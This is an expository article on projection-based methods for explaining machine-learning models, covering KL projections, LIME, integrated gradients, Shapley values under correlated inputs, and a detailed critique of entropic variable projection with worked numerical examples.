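# Projection-based methods for explaining the behaviour of learned models

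## What it means to explain a model by projection

A learned model is a function $f$, fitted to data, that maps inputs to a prediction. For example, a bank's credit model maps an applicant's income, debts and age to an estimated risk of default. Many learned models, especially neural networks, have so many internal parameters that nobody can tell from the formula why the model gave one applicant a high risk. Explainability research tries to supply such reasons, usually as attributions, which are statements of how much, or in what way, an input or an internal variable contributes to the model's output.

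Projection-based methods replace a complicated object with the closest member of a simpler set, then derive their attributions from the replacement or from what it leaves out.

A local explanation concerns a single prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, yet the explanation of one prediction pointed to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A global explanation concerns behaviour over a whole dataset. *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interpretability* (Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) tracks how a model's predictions and error rate over a test set change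 as the average of one input goes up or down. Neither kind of explanation can replace the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, an input that matters globally may be irrelevant to a particular prediction, and vice versa.

### Projection in the plane

Dropping a perpendicular from a point to a line through the origin gives the closest point on the line. A point already on the line stays where it is, so repeating the operation changes nothing. In linear algebra, this property defines a projector, which is any matrix $P$ with $P^2 = P$.

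If $P$ also equals its transpose, $P^\top = P$, the projector is orthogonal. The remainder $x - Px$ is then perpendicular to the line, and $Px is the point on the line closest to $x$. A projector with $P^\top \neq P$ is oblique. It also maps $x$ onto the line, but along a direction that is not perpendicular to it, and it sends every vector in that direction to zero.

Take the vectors $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.8, 0.6)$. Both have length 1, and their inner product is 0.8. The orthogonal projector onto the line through $b$ is

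$$P = bb^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Pa = (0.64,\ 0.48) = 0.8\,b .$$

The remainder, $(0.36, -0.48)$, has length 0.6 and is perpendicular to $b$.

Now keep the same line but demand that $a$ go to zero. With $n = (0, 1)$, a vector perpendicular to $a$, the oblique projector is

$$Q = \frac{b\,n^\top}{n^\top b} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4/3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Qb = b, \quad Qa = (0, 0).$$

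Squaring $Q$ gives $Q$, so it is a projector, though not a symmetric one. It approximates $a$ less well than the orthogonal projector does, since the remainder is now all of $a$, with length 1. However, it gives $a$ no component along $b$, whereas the orthogonal projector gives $a$ a component of 0.8 along $b$ merely because the angle between the two vectors is acute.

The same geometry applies to random variables. For variables with mean zero and variance one, the inner product is the average of their product, so two inputs with correlation 0.8 have the same angle between them as $a$ and $b$. "Closest" then means smallest average squared error, and $0.8\,b$ is the best linear prediction of $a$ from $b$. Much of the dispute over how to explain models with correlated inputs is about whether an explanation should include that 0.8.

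### Projecting a probability distribution

To project a distribution one first has to say how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a discrete variable is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so there are two ways to find the member of a permitted set $\mathcal{P}$ that lies closest to a starting distribution $q$:

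$$p_I = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q), \qquad p_M = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p).$$

Minimising the KL divergence over its first argument gives the information projection, and minimising it over the second gives the moment projection. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) uses these names but also the more common machine-learning ones, "reverse KL" for the information projection and "forward KL" for the moment projection.

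The word "projection" has a geometric basis. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, treated minimizing divergence as projecting a distribution $q$ onto a convex set of distributions. The projection $p_I$ satisfies a version of Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in place of squared distance, so that $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q) \geq \mathrm{KL}(p \Vert p_I) + \mathrm{KL}(p_I \Vert q)$ for every $p$ in the set.

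*TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, explains the difference between the two directions by how they treat outcomes with zero probability. In $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$, an outcome with $p_i = 0$ adds nothing to the divergence, however likely it was under $q$, but putting any weight on an outcome that $q$ rules out makes the divergence infinite. $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ is infinite if $p$ rules out an outcome that $q$ allows. Suppose $q$ has two peaks and $\mathcal{P}$ contains only single-peaked bell curves. The information projection tends to cover one peak and miss the other, whereas the moment projection spreads over both. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) gives the example of a mixture of two bell curves with weights 0.3 and 0.7. Its moment projection is the single bell curve with the same mean, 0.4, and the same variance, 1.93, as the mixture.

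For explanations a different kind of set matters more, namely all distributions in which some input has a chosen mean. Imagine a test set with three observations, whose values on one input are 0, 1 and 2. Each has weight one third, so the mean is 1. Someone wants to know how the model behaves when the mean is 1.5. Three ways of getting there:

| Method | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 501 | $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ |
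|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information projection | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.220 |
| Moment projection, old values only | 0.137 | 0.226 | 0.637 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.210 |
| Old weights nearly untouched, one invented outlier | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.001 | infinite | 0.001 |

So long as only the values 0, 1 and 2 may carry weight, the two projections nearly agree. The moment projection holds on to a little more of the observation at 0, because it pays for losing weight there. (The divergence between the two solutions is 0.006, exactly the gap between 0.197 and 0.203, as Pythagoras requires.)

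The moment projection has no minimum here, because an outlier can raise the mean to 1.5 with an arbitrarily small divergence. Moving a thousandth of the weight to a fictitious observation at 501 is enough, and $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ stays close to zero. An outlier further away would need less weight, so the divergence would be smaller still. Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* uses as a guarantee of diversity, limits the change in any single probability to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, or about 0.02 in this case, but the mean still moves by half a unit. The information projection excludes such outliers because any weight on an unseen value makes the divergence infinite. Bachoc and colleagues count this among the advantages of their choice, since the stressed test set consists of the original observations with new weights and requires no invented ones.

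### Three objects to project

Explanation methods apply projection to a data distribution, to the model's function, or to a network's activations. Projecting the distribution of the test data produces a reweighted or shifted test set, which researchers can use to plot how predictions and errors change as an input changes. Entropic variable projection, the method of Bachoc and colleagues, does this by information projection. Projecting the function produces a simpler one, such as a linear function or a sum of single-input effects. Its coefficients or components serve as attributions, and its misfit to the original function measures how much the simplification lost. Activations are the vectors of numbers that a network's layers compute for a given input. Projecting such a vector onto a chosen subspace gives the part that lies in that subspace, which a researcher can keep or delete to see how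 the output changes.

Two unrelated techniques are also called projection. The "variable projection" algorithm of Gene Golub and Victor Pereyra fits models by least squares when some parameters enter linearly. It solves for those parameters exactly and searches only over the rest, and it is not a way to explain a finished model. The two-dimensional scatter maps that analysts draw to visualise large datasets are also called projections, but they show which observations resemble one another and involve no attribution.

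### Gradients, LIME and Shapley values

The main alternatives to projection fall into two families, but the categories overlap. LIME and KernelSHAP, usually classed as perturbation methods, can also be derived as projections of a function.

Gradient-based attribution starts from the slope $\partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes as input $i$ changes, and often multiplies it by $x_i$. The slope is the coefficient in a linear model, but it can be misleading in a network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns no credit to the function's only input.

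Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, a value that stands for the absence of the input (a black image, say). It adds up the slopes along the straight line from baseline to input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

For the flat function with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 along half of the path and 0 along the other half, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, and an input on which $f$ does not depend gets zero. The method requires a usable gradient, which rules out ensembles of decision trees. Later work found counterexamples to the original claim that it is the only method satisfying certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) cite these counterexamples in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations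 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* and prove uniqueness under four other sets of axioms.

Perturbation-based attribution needs no gradient. It changes the inputs, runs the model again and compares outputs. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup classifier, fits a simple surrogate $g$ to the model in the neighbourhood of one input $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

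For a text, each $z$ is a copy with some words deleted at random, and $z'$ is the list of zeros and ones that records which words remain. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets less like the original. $G$ is usually the set of linear functions, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for example by forbidding more than $K$ non-zero coefficients. The coefficients of the fitted function are the explanation. If $f$ is highly non-linear even close to $x$, no linear surrogate will be faithful, though the size of the fitting error gives some indication of this.

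The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payout among players. In explanation the players are the $n$ inputs, $N$ is the set of all of them, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are "present". The credit of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The attribution to input $i$ is the average change in $v$ when $i$ is added, taken over all orders in which the inputs can be added one at a time. The number of subsets doubles with each extra input, so practical versions approximate this average.

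These methods can disagree even when correlation between inputs plays no role. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley value with the same baseline gives each input one half, since neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues consider preferring either answer somewhat subjective.

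The Shapley formula also does not specify how to handle absent inputs, and a model cannot run on only some of its inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the popular SHAP method, defines $v(S)$ as a conditional expectation, the average output among cases that match $x$ on the inputs in $S$. Because that average is hard to compute, the paper approximates it with a marginal average, which draws the absent inputs from the whole population as if they were independent of those present. The two averages are equal when the inputs are independent.

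### The correlated-inputs example

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be standard normal inputs with correlation 0.8, and let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. For the observation $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$, the prediction is 1.

The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero everywhere, so gradient methods give it nothing. Marginal Shapley values give it nothing either. With conditional averaging the four values of $v$ are 0 with no inputs present, 1 with $x_1$ alone, $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ with $x_2$ alone, and 1 with both. Hence

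$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.6 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.8, \qquad \phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1.6) = 0.2 .$$

The explanation attributes four fifths of the prediction to an input that the model never uses. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives the general rule for two inputs of this kind in a linear model. The ignored input's attribution is half the product of the correlation between the inputs, the other input's coefficient and the ignored input's value.

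Conditional Shapley values can give credit to inputs a model doesn't use, even outside textbook cases. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten available inputs, and the other seven still received credit. They warn that a fairness audit could therefore wrongly find that a model relies on an attribute it never uses.

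*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) calls it "very odd" to give a non-zero value to a feature that has no influence, and cites the game-theoretic axiom that forbids it. But the axiom applies to $v$, and under conditional averaging $v$ can change when $x_2$ is added to the known inputs, even if $f$ does not depend on $x_2$. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, conclude that conditional averaging should not be used. They argue that feeding a value to an algorithm is an intervention, and that intervening on one input leaves the others unchanged, so the average over absent inputs should ignore their correlation with the known ones.

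A drawback of marginal averaging is that it runs the model on combinations of inputs that do not occur, such as Rozenfeld's example of a fifteen-year-old with a driving licence. In the correlated-inputs example, observations with $x_2 = 2$ have $X_1$ values centred on 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Marginal averaging ignores this dependence and can pair $x_2 = 2$ with $X_1 = -1$, which is more than four standard deviations from that centre. This does no harm for the model $f = x_1$, which behaves the same everywhere, but a model with millions of parameters may do anything in a region where it had no training data. Rozenfeld still prefers marginal averaging and treats this as a practical defect to repair. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) is more tolerant of conditional values, because shared credit can reveal hidden dependencies.

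The value 0.8 is wrong as a description of the function, because changing $x_2$ alone never changes the output. It is defensible as a description of what can be inferred about the output from $x_2$, since learning that $x_2 = 2$ raises the expected prediction from 0 to 1.6. That 1.6 is the orthogonal projection from the plane, $0.8\,b$, evaluated at $x_2 = 2$, and the answer of zero corresponds to the oblique projection. Methods that project distributions, functions or activations also require this choice, and the example can be used to compare them all by how much credit they give $x_2$.

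## Reweighting the test data: entropic variable projection

Entropic variable projection changes the weight of each test observation but leaves the observations and the model unchanged. For example, in a census dataset with an average age of 38.6, an analyst can give older people more weight until the weighted average is 45, then recompute the weighted share of people whom the model places in the high-income class. If the share rises, higher age is associated with more favourable predictions. The analyst doesn't need to run the model again, because the prediction for each person stays the same.

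Many sets of weights would raise the average age to 45. The method picks the set closest to equal weights in KL divergence, which makes it an information projection of the test data onto the distributions with the required mean. Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) prove in *Explaining machine learning models using entropic variable projection* that this projection exists and is unique, and give a formula for the weights.

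### From a new mean to new weights

Let the test set contain $n$ cases. Case $i$ has a list of inputs $X_i$, a true outcome $Y_i$ and a prediction $\hat Y_i = f(X_i)$, and $x_i$ is its value on the one input of interest. Every case starts with probability $1/n$. For a target mean $t$, the new probabilities solve

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{i=1}^n p_i \log (n p_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i = 1, \quad \sum_i p_i x_i = t .$$

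Setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero gives $\log(n p_i) = \xi x_i + \text{constant}$, so the weights are exponential in the input:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\xi x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\xi x_j}} .$$

A positive $\xi$ favours cases with large values of the input, a negative $\xi$ favours small values, and $\xi = 0$ gives back the original test set. The right $\xi$ for a given $t$ is the minimum of the convex function

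$$H(\xi) = \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\xi x_i}\Big) - \xi t .$$

The slope of $H$ is the weighted mean minus $t$, so the weighted mean equals $t$ where the slope is zero. Finding this point requires searching over a single number, which gradient descent does quickly.

The three observations from the previous section have input values 0, 1 and 2, and suppose the model predicts 0, 0 and 1 for them. We want to reweight them so that the mean input rises from 1 to 1.25. With $r = e^\xi$, this requires $(r + 2r^2)/(1 + r + r^2) = 1.25$, so $r = 1.468$ and $\xi = 0.384$.

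| Input | Prediction | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.318 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.466 |

The share of positive predictions therefore rises from 0.333 to 0.466. If the true outcomes are 0, 1 and 1, the model is wrong only about the middle case, and the same weights reduce the error rate from 0.333 to 0.318. Lowering the mean to 0.75 reverses the order of the probabilities, and the share of positives falls to 0.216. The share changes slightly more when the mean is raised than when it is lowered, which a single importance score would not show.

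### The theorem and where it came from

The general theorem replaces the single input by any function $\Phi$ of a case's inputs, prediction and true outcome. $\Phi$ may have several components, with one target for each. The weights become

$$\lambda_i = \exp\big(\langle \xi, \Phi(X_i, \hat Y_i, Y_i)\rangle - \log Z(\xi)\big), \qquad Z(\xi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\langle \xi, \Phi(X_i, \hat Y_i, Y_i)\rangle},$$

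with $p_i = \lambda_i / n$. There are two conditions. The target must be an average of the observed values of $\Phi$ in which every case has positive weight, and the covariance matrix of $\Phi$ over the test set must be invertible, which rules out redundant components. For the mean of one input, both conditions reduce to $\min x_i < t < \max x_i$. No reweighting can make the average age of a group exceed the age of its oldest member.

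$\Phi$ can also depend on the model's errors. An analyst can require a lower error rate and see how the average inputs change, which shows what kind of case the model handles well.

The mathematics comes from Csiszár's papers of 1975 and 1984, whose results Bachoc and colleagues simplify and apply to the empirical distribution of a test set. The idea of explaining a function by perturbing the distribution of its inputs comes from sensitivity analysis, which studies computer codes such as engineering simulations. Bachoc and colleagues credit in particular *Density modification-based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2015), by Paul Lemaître and five co-authors, including Gamboa. An engineer can run a simulation at any input, but a learned model is trustworthy only near the data it learned from, so the reweighting has to stay close to the test distribution.

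Bachoc, Gamboa and two colleagues posted the first version, *Entropic Variable Boosting for Explainability & Interpretability in Machine Learning*, on 17 October 2018. Max Halford then joined them, and "projection" replaced "boosting", which in machine learning usually means combining many weak models, in the method's name. In March 2020 the five presented the work to MASCOT-NUM, a French research network on computer codes, as *Global explanation of machine learning with sensitivity analysis*. The latest version includes thanks to a reviewer and cites the European Union's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, so it was written more than two years after the first. It also adds two experiments, one on photographs of faces and one on correlated inputs.

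Their first Python package was ethik. *Explainability in Machine Learning Using Counterfactuals distributions* (Loubes and Risser, 2022) presents the later software, GEMS, as a "distributional what-if machine".

### Reading the results

Once the weights are known, every summary of the test set has a stressed version. For a two-class model these include the share of positive predictions and the error rate,

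$$\mathrm{P1}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lambda_i f(X_i), \qquad \mathrm{ER}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lambda_i \mathbf{1}\{f(X_i) \neq Y_i\} .$$

With more than two classes, the analyst computes the share of cases that the model assigns to each. For a model with a numerical output, the analyst instead computes the weighted mean of the predictions, their variance and the root mean squared error.

The printed formula for the "false positive rate" needs correcting. In both the early and the late text, it divides the weighted number of false positives by the weighted number of *predicted* positives, which gives what statisticians call the false discovery rate. The usual denominator is the number of all cases whose real outcome is negative. If 800 of 1,000 cases are really negative and the model flags 100 cases, 40 of them wrongly, the false positive rate is 40/800, or 5%, while the printed formula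 gives 40/100, or 40%.

The difference matters for the paper's ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against this quantity. (In an ordinary ROC curve the model's decision threshold varies, whereas here the threshold is fixed and the stress varies.) Reweighting changes how common real positives are, so the false discovery rate would change even if the model's error rates within each class stayed constant. A curve drawn from the printed formula can therefore move for reasons unrelated to the model.

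Raising average age by five and raising average schooling by five are not comparable stresses. The method therefore uses a common scale $\tau$ from $-1$ to $1$. With $t_0$ for the original mean and $q_{0.05}$ and $q_{0.95}$ for the values below which 5% and 95% of the cases lie,

$$t = \begin{cases} t_0 + \tau\,(q_{0.95} - t_0) & \text{if } \tau \geq 0,\\ t_0 + \tau\,(t_0 - q_{0.05}) & \text{if } \tau < 0 . \end{cases}$$

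At $\tau = 1$, the reweighted mean of the input equals its original 95% quantile. The theorem does not apply if this quantile is the input's largest or smallest value. For example, a yes/no input that equals 1 in more than 5% of cases has a 95% quantile of 1, but the theorem requires a mean strictly below 1. A closest distribution still exists here, with equal weight on all cases where the input is 1 and zero weight on the rest, but no finite $\xi$ produces it.

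The same machinery covers stresses other than a change in one mean. To change an input's variance but keep its mean, let $\Phi = (x, x^2)$ and set the two targets accordingly. To change the covariance of two inputs and keep both means, use $\Phi = (x_1, x_2, x_1x_2)$. The variance stress is impossible for a yes/no input, because $x^2 = x$ makes the covariance matrix singular. (The variance of such an input follows from its mean anyway.)

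### Tables of people and houses

The main demonstration uses the Adult Income data, which records 14 attributes for each of about 32,000 people and whether they earn more than \$50,000 a year. Bachoc and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds an ensemble of decision trees, on 25,600 people. They then stressed five numeric inputs over the remaining 6,400, at 21 values of $\tau$.

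Years of education stood out in all three models, which predicted high income more often as education increased. Age had an effect mainly at the lower end. The early version of Bachoc and colleagues' paper also says that the benefit of age stops at about $\tau = 0.25$, "corresponding to 34 years old". That cannot be right, because any positive $\tau$ puts the average age above the original 38.6. The later version omits the sentence.

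The error rate followed a different pattern from the predictions. It was most sensitive to increases in education and weekly working hours, and long hours made the task hardest. Reweighting cannot change whether the model is right about any one person, so these curves show that people with long hours are harder to classify. The paper's explanation is that high earners usually work long hours, but long hours do not always bring a high income. When education and hours were stressed together, XGBoost's predictions for the most educated people decreased slightly beyond 52 hours a week, while those for people with less than 12 years of education did not.

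The house-price example used a random forest and the Boston Housing data, which has 506 observations and 13 inputs. The forest's built-in importance scores were far higher for two inputs than for the rest: `lstat` (the share of lower-status residents) at 15,227 and `rm` (the average number of rooms) at 14,852. The next was `dis`, distance to employment centres, at 2,413. The stressed means also show the direction of each input's effect and any asymmetry. Moving `rm` from $\tau = 0$ to $0.5$ raised the average predicted price by 6.80, but moving it from $-0.5$ to $0$ raised the price by only 3.0. For `lstat`, the two changes in price were nearly equal, at $-5.26$ and $-5.1$.

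In the upward ranking, `rm` is followed by `zn`, the share of land zoned for large plots, at 4.60, and `chas`, which marks areas bordering the Charles River, at 2.74, although neither is among the forest's five most important inputs. One plausible reason is that areas with large plots also have larger houses and richer residents, so weighting towards them changes `rm` and `lstat` as well. The published curves cannot separate this indirect effect from a direct effect of zoning on the forest's output.

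### Simulated data

A simulation allows the curves to be checked against known coefficients. It used a million cases with five independent standard normal inputs and yes/no outcomes generated from a logistic model. The early text gives the coefficients as $(-4, 2, 0, 2, 4)$ and the later one as $(-4, -2, 0, 2, 4)$, a correction that fits the stated aim of recovering signs as well as sizes. The curves recovered both the signs and the order of the coefficients.

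The test was easy because the inputs were independent, so one input's curve could not reflect another's effect, and because the curves used the simulated outcomes $Y_i$ in place of a model's predictions. The experiment thus checks whether reweighting recovers a data-generating process, without involving a learned model. The curves also do not recover the ratio between coefficients. By a standard normal approximation, moving an input to its 95% quantile raises the share of ones from 0.50 to about 0.69 for a coefficient of 2 and to about 0.84 for a coefficient of 4. Doubling the coefficient less than doubles the effect, from 0.19 to 0.34, because a share cannot exceed one.

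### Images, and the comparison with LIME and SHAP

MNIST is a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. A convolutional network trained on 60,000 of these images classified over 99% of another 10,000 correctly. The paper treats every pixel as an input and compares the network's predictions on those 10,000 images at $\tau = 1$ (pixel bright) with those at $\tau = -1$ (pixel at background level). A score of 0.15 for a pixel and a digit means that the share of images classified as that digit is 15 percentage points higher when the pixel is bright. From the resulting maps, the paper concludes that the network recognises a 6 more by its lower part than by its top stroke.

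The computation for all pixels and all ten digits took 9 seconds on a laptop, or 10 according to another passage of the early text. Averaging the LIME and SHAP explanations over all test images of a seven took about 7 and 10 hours, respectively. These times are not directly comparable, because LIME and SHAP rerun the network many times to explain each image, whereas entropic variable projection reweights one stored prediction per image and does not explain individual images. Averaging the LIME and SHAP explanations discards the detail about individual images that the reruns produced.

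The maps show where sixes have ink, but they are weak evidence about which of that ink the network uses. Almost every pixel is blank in more than 5% of the images, so its 5% quantile is zero, the smallest possible value. At $\tau = -1$ the weighted test set therefore contains only the images in which the pixel is blank, and the score compares how often the network predicts "6" in two groups of real images. Since the network is almost always right, a map made from the true labels alone would look much the same, as would the map of a second accurate network that relied on entirely different pixels.

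The authors repeated the exercise on CelebA, a set of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with a network trained to predict whether annotators had called a person attractive. The analysis took about three minutes for 12,288 colour values per image. In the maps, hair mattered more for men and the contour of the face more for women. The predictions were less accurate this time, at 86% for women and 78% for men on the test photographs, so they could differ more from the labels. But the maps also included the photographs used for training, on which accuracy was 95% for women and 92% for men.

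### Cost and convergence

Evaluating $H$ takes one pass over the $n$ cases, and the procedure repeats for each of the $p$ inputs, so the running time is $O(np)$. Measured times at 21 stress levels are consistent with this: 10,000 cases took 0.76 seconds with 10 inputs and 82.5 seconds with 1,000 inputs, while a million cases with 10 inputs took 86.0 seconds. These times do not depend on how slow the model is.

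Bachoc and colleagues prove that if the test cases are independent draws from a population, the Wasserstein distance between the reweighted sample and the reweighted population shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/(p+2)}$. This distance measures how far the mass of one distribution must move, at minimum, to turn it into the other. The proof assumes bounded data and a bounded, smooth enough $\Phi$.

For the 14 attributes of the Adult data, the exponent is $-1/16$, so halving the bound would take $2^{16}$, or 65,536, times as many people. For 784 pixels, the bound is useless in practice. But it is looser than necessary for the curves, because it covers every feature of a distribution with $p + 2$ dimensions, while each point on a curve is only one average. The same proof shows that the error in $\xi$ shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, and averages of bounded outputs converge at that faster rate too.

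### How much of the sample remains

Unequal weights make a sample behave like a smaller one. The usual measure of this effect is the effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}} = 1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which is $n$ when the weights are equal and 1 when one case has all the weight. In the worked example it falls from 3 to 2.74.

For a standard normal input whose mean rises by $\delta$, the weights are proportional to $e^{\delta x}$, and in a large sample

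$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{\delta x}\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,e^{2\delta x}} = \frac{e^{\delta^2}}{e^{2\delta^2}} = e^{-\delta^2} .$$

The 95% quantile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so $\tau = 1$ leaves $e^{-2.71}$, or about 7% of the sample.

| $\tau$ | Rise in mean (standard deviations) | Effective share | Out of 6,400 cases | Out of 506 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
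| 0.25 | 0.41 | 84% | 5,404 | 427 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 51% | 3,254 | 257 |
| 0.75 | 1.23 | 22% | 1,397 | 110 |
| 1.00 | 1.645 | 7% | 428 | 34 |

The last two columns assume a normal input and use the sizes of the Adult test set and the Boston data. For a share near one half, the standard error grows from 0.6 percentage points with 6,400 equally weighted cases to about 2.4 points with 428 effective cases. An error of that size is tolerable for the large effects in the Adult data. In the Boston data, with 34 effective cases, the outer ends of a curve may reflect a few unusual houses.

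Bachoc and colleagues do not discuss effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$. Readers cannot detect a drop in effective sample size from the shape of the curve between $\tau = -1$ and $\tau = 1$, because the same few extreme cases dominate neighbouring points and keep the curve smooth even where it is unreliable. Printing $n_{\text{eff}}$ beside each stress level would be easy, since the weights are already available.

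### Correlated inputs

In the earlier example, the two inputs are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Raising the mean of $x_2$ by 1 gives more weight to cases with large $x_2$, which tend to have large $x_1$ too. The average of $x_1$, and therefore the average output, rises by 0.8. Raising the mean of $x_1$ by 1 raises the average output by 1. The method therefore gives $x_2$ four fifths of the effect it gives $x_1$, even though the model ignores $x_2$.

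Weights that depend only on $x_2$ leave the mix of cases at any given value of $x_2$ unchanged. The curve for $x_2$ therefore depends on the model only through $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_2]$, the average prediction among cases with that value. The model $g(x_1, x_2) = 0.8\,x_2$ uses only the second input, but its average predictions given $x_2$ match those of $f$, so the two models have the same curve for $x_2$. An analyst could tell them apart only from the curve for $x_1$, because raising the mean of $x_1$ by 1 raises the average output of $f$ by 1 and that of $g$ by 0.64.

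For small stresses the link to ordinary projection is exact. The slope of the mean prediction at $t = t_0$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), x_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_2)},$$

the coefficient from a least-squares regression of the predictions on $x_2$ alone. This is the orthogonal projection of the previous section, and it includes the 0.8 for the same reason.

Bachoc and colleagues regard preserving correlations as a strength because raising one input and leaving the others alone, like marginal averaging, can produce cases that do not occur. The same argument appears in the documentation of ethik, according to which the package will "only consider realistic scenarios" and will not build fake examples.

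The objection is that $f$ never used $x_2$, however realistic the scenario. It has practical weight because ethik also offers the method as a check that decisions do not rest on protected attributes such as gender. For a yes/no attribute the stressed share of positive predictions is easy to write down. If the model approves a share $r_0$ of one group and $r_1$ of the other, then

$$\mathrm{P1}_t = (1 - t)\,r_0 + t\,r_1 .$$

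The curve is a straight line whose slope is the difference in approval rates. An auditor who cares about unequal outcomes wants this difference, including any part that arises through income or occupation. But the slope does not establish whether the model used gender. The line can be steep because of income or occupation alone, or flat because a direct effect of gender cancels an indirect one.

### Removing the borrowed effect

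The covariance stress offers a reply to this objection. In a simulation of 2,000 cases with three inputs, the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.5. The outcome depended on the first and third inputs, with coefficients 1 and $-1$, but not on the second. Raising the mean of the second input raised the share of ones, as expected from the correlation. This effect vanished when the mean of the first input was held fixed and the covariance of the two was constrained to be zero. The first input kept its effect under the corresponding constraints.

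For comparison, they computed Shapley values for the same data and got about 0.45, 0.06 and 0.49. The second input's value is small, but it could reflect either a direct influence or a correlation. Computing the Shapley values took about 110 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for their own method.

The paper describes the result as distinguishing correlation from causation for any predictor, and reports finding no other method in the literature that does this. That is an overstatement for a model's output, because changing $x_2$ alone and rerunning the model leads to the same conclusion, and marginal Shapley values are zero for an input the model ignores. Reweighting adds a way to make the distinction using only real cases. When the method is applied to outcomes in the world instead of model outputs, as in the simulation, the causal reading also requires the dataset to contain every common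 cause of the input and the outcome, which the simulation guaranteed by design.

Constraining the covariance to zero also narrows the data, because the smallest change in weights that removes a correlation takes weight from cases that are extreme on both inputs in the correlated direction. For two standard normal inputs with correlation $\rho$, each variance falls from 1 to $1 - \rho^2$, so at $\rho = 0.8$ each standard deviation falls to 0.6. Results on the reweighted data therefore describe the model's behaviour on inputs that are both uncorrelated and less varied.

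If one also raises the mean of the second input by $\delta$ and holds the first at its old mean, the effective sample shrinks to

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} = (1-\rho^2)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2 (1+\rho^2)}{(1-\rho^2)^2}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and a stress to the 95% quantile, this is about 0.2%, or four of the paper's 2,000 cases. In the correlated-inputs example, with $\rho = 0.8$ and $\delta = 1$, it is about one case in a million.

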